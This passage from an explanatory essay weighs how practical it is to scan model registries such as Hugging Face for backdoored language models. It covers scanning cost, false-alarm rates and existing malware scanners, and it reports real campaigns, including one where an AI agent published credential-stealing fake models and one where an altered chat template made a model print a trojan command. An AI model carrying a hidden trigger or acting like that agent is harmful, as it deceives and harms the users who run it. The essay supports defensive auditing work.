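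Scanning 100,000 models at one day each would take one machine 274 years, and a day wasn't enough for BAIT on the small Gemma models. A large company with thousands of machines could do this, but it is a lot of computation for a first check.

Running Haselhorst and colleagues' activation-matched fine-tuning across a whole registry would be expensive, but reading the rankings would be a larger problem. Reading 100,000 rankings at ten minutes each would take about eight years of full-time work. The method is therefore much better suited to auditing one important model, or to the last stage of a longer process, than to scanning a registry.

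False alarms may be a bigger burden than the computation. The largest registry, Hugging Face, now has over three million models, so a false positive rate of 1% would produce about 33,000 false alarms. If each took a person an hour to resolve, resolving them all would take 16 years of full-time work.

### What registries check now

Hugging Face (2026) reports that its registry grew to more than 2 million public models in 2025. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, counted 3,273,389 public model repositories in November 2026. The registry is therefore gaining thousands of models a day, so even after the backlog was cleared, a scanner with a 1% false positive rate would raise dozens of false alarms daily.

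Hugging Face already scans uploads, but mostly for malicious code. According to its *Malware Scanning* page, a malware scanner checks every file each time someone changes a repository, and users see a warning if it finds a file unsafe. Other checks look for leaked passwords and dangerous pickle files. Sharing weights as pickle files is risky because this Python format can run code as soon as someone loads the file.

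Outside companies provide further scanners. According to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* pages, Protect AI's product looks for exploits in pickle, Keras and other model formats, while JFrog's analyses any code it finds in a model file, because such code isn't always malicious. VirusTotal (2025), a malware-analysis service that works with Hugging Face, also concentrates on risky code and unsafe file formats. None of these scanners is designed to find behaviour a model has learned. A sleeper agent saved in a safe file format would pass them all, because its weights are just numbers.

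### What has turned up in the wild

Recent attacks on Hugging Face users have relied on malicious code. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a repository that imitated an OpenAI model and reached the top of the trending list in May 2026. Users who followed its instructions ran a script, which installed software that stole passwords and cryptocurrency. The repository showed about 244,000 downloads within 18 hours, although the attackers probably inflated that number.

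ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes a November campaign in which an AI agent published fake models that stole login details. One contained no weights and still drew no warning. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the same day.

Düzgün's scan found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads in total. In the main campaign, the attacker hid a Windows trojan at the end of the model file and later changed the chat template, which formats every prompt before it reaches the model. The new template made the model print a command that would unpack the trojan. The attack doesn't depend on anything the model has learned, so an auditor who examined only the weights could easily miss it, even though it would look much like a backdoored model to a user.

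There seems to be no public report of a real attacker planting a backdoor in the weights of a model on Hugging Face. The registry does host backdoored language models, including two that Bullwinkel and colleagues scanned, but both exist for research, and one is named llama2-7B-backdoor-DEPLOYMENT. Attackers may have little reason to backdoor weights, because malicious code can take over a computer as soon as someone runs it, while a backdoor needs a trigger and usually controls only what the model writes. This could change as more people let models run commands and handle private data.

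The lack of known cases is weak evidence that there are none. Companies find malicious code because they search for it in every upload, and nobody has reported a comparable search for learned backdoors. An auditor whose detector catches 88% of backdoors would have to scan about 34,000 randomly chosen models and find no backdoors to show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 10,000 is backdoored.

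Düzgün's count of five malicious models among 3.27 million gives a rough comparison. That rate, about one in 655,000, is far below the one in 10,000 assumed above. If learned backdoors were equally rare, the stronger detector would raise about 7,400 false alarms for every correct one. The count leaves out repositories that Hugging Face had already removed, such as the 13 from the November campaign, so malicious uploads are more common than this figure suggests.

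### The case for scanning weights

Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that registries are a good place to look for backdoors. Training a language model is expensive, so people reuse one another's models, and an attacker who compromises one popular model can reach many users. Their scanner doesn't change the model or slow it down afterwards, and an operator can add it to existing checks. They also expect few false alarms, because the scanner flags a model only if a candidate trigger substantially changes the model's behaviour, which they consider unlikely unless something is wrong with the model.

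This gives more reason for optimism than an anomaly score could, but the principle isn't perfect. A harmless phrase nearly made the scanner flag a clean Llama 2 model. Microsoft describes the false positive rate as low and recommends the scanner as one part of a wider defence, but it has not published error rates from use on a real registry. For its own model catalogue, Microsoft Foundry, it mentions a service that scans high-visibility models for malware.

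Without those error rates, a registry's operators can't tell whether the scanner would produce a manageable list of suspects or tens of thousands of false alarms. Microsoft could estimate the false positive rate without labelled models by scanning a random sample of 3,000 models from Hugging Face. If one model in 10,000 is backdoored, the sample would contain 0.3 backdoored models on average. Nearly every alarm would be false, so the share of models flagged would be a good estimate of the false positive rate. Investigating those alarms would be manageable, and would also be a first systematic search for a learned backdoor planted by a real attacker.
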